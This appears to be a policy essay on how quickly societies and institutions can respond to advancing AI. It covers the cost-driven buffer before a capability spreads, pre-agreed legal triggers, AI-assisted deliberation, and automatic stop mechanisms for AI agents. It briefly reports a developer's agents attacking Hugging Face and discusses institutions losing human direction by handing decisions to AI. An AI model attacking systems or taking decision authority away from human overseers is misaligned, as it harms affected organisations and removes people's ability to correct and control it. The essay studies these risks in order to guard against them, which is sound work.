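Suppose the first model with a given capability costs $1 billion to train, and the capability becomes widely available when the cost falls to $10 million. Forethought estimates that better algorithms cut training costs threefold a year. At that rate, the buffer between the first model and wide availability would last 4.2 years, enough time to pass something like the EU AI Act. If automated research made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the buffer would last about five months.

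A developer can lengthen the buffer by holding a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos from February to June 2026. A thief who stole the weights could end the buffer immediately. The buffer also doesn't protect against the developer's own systems, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and co-authors, describes how society could use the time to adapt. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. If someone planned to attack a power grid, for example, the threat of prison might deter them, well-maintained software might stop the attack, and spare transformers would help restore power. Bernardi and co-authors propose a repeating cycle in which society assesses the risks, chooses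 its responses and carries them out.

That cycle is a form of trial and error, so it has to run faster when AI improves faster. Avoidance and defence against irreversible harm have to be ready before the harm occurs.

### Rules agreed in advance

Deciding what to do often takes up much of the response lag. Suppose officials take 2 months to notice a new capability, 18 to agree on a law and 4 to put it into effect. If legislators had agreed in advance what should happen once AI could do a particular thing, the response would take 6 months instead of 24. A capability that doubled every four months would then grow less than threefold before the response took effect, instead of 64-fold.

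OpenAI's thresholds and Amodei's proposal to block inadequately protected models are rules of this kind. The same is true of the emergency plans that Chan and colleagues recommend for major cyberattacks, biological incidents, mass unemployment and loss of control. The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening limits worked in a similar way.

Such rules can fail when the trigger is badly chosen or when models become too capable for the test that measures it, as has happened with Anthropic's most concrete research tests. Companies can also change their own thresholds, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for replication. A law is harder to change, but the EU postponed its high-risk duties at the last moment. A useful rule would therefore state in advance what happens if the measurement fails, for instance that a company must assume it has crossed the threshold.

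### Help from AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. AI could help institutions move faster by forecasting when a capability will arrive, summarising evidence and drafting rules.

AI may also help people agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model draft statements of a group's shared position on questions that divide opinion in Britain. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, so the result is weak evidence about legislators who gain votes by disagreeing.

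AI is already helping with defence. Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own to improve security, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Claude has sped up the work. One company can do this quickly because it controls its own systems. AI models have also found weaknesses in mathematical systems used for encryption, according to Business Standard. If one of those systems had to be replaced, thousands of organisations would have to change their software, however quickly AI designed the new one.

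MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which of the problems raised by an intelligence explosion can wait for help from aligned superintelligence. If that help arrives before a decision is due, people may do better to leave the hard thinking until then. They identify two kinds of problem that cannot wait. Some arise before the help is available. For instance, AI that can help design a biological weapon may come before AI that anyone can trust to organise the defence. Others can be solved only in advance. An agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will lead, and slow institutions need time to reform.

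They therefore recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries now, removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI, and testing AI tools for negotiation and advice before an explosion begins. They would also start work early on the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. The details of those laws could probably wait for better advice, but a first claim to a valuable resource might be hard to undo. The approach depends on people being able to tell when an AI adviser is trustworthy, and Lifland doubts they will learn to do this within a year or two.

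Even trustworthy advice takes time to consider. If people need two months of an eight-month process to read, argue and vote, AI can make the process at most four times as fast. To speed it up further, they would have to let AI systems make some of the decisions. If AI capabilities doubled every month, an institution that wanted to act within one doubling would have a month to notice the problem, decide and respond. It might manage that only by handing most of the work to AI. People would then be approving decisions they had no time to understand, and the institution would no longer be under human direction.

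Lotz cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, which suggests that some people in the industry would accept such a handover. Amodei has disputed Axios's reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. OpenAI would tie its limits on AI to what people can do, so that AI could become more capable as safety methods and human abilities improved.

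People could also delegate only the decision to stop to software. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, which gives people time to work out what is happening. Software could cut off an AI agent or suspend a training run within seconds, and leave people to decide over days or weeks whether to restart it. This suits cases where stopping by mistake does little harm. It would be much less useful in a war, where stopping could mean defeat and commanders would be under the most pressure to let AI decide.
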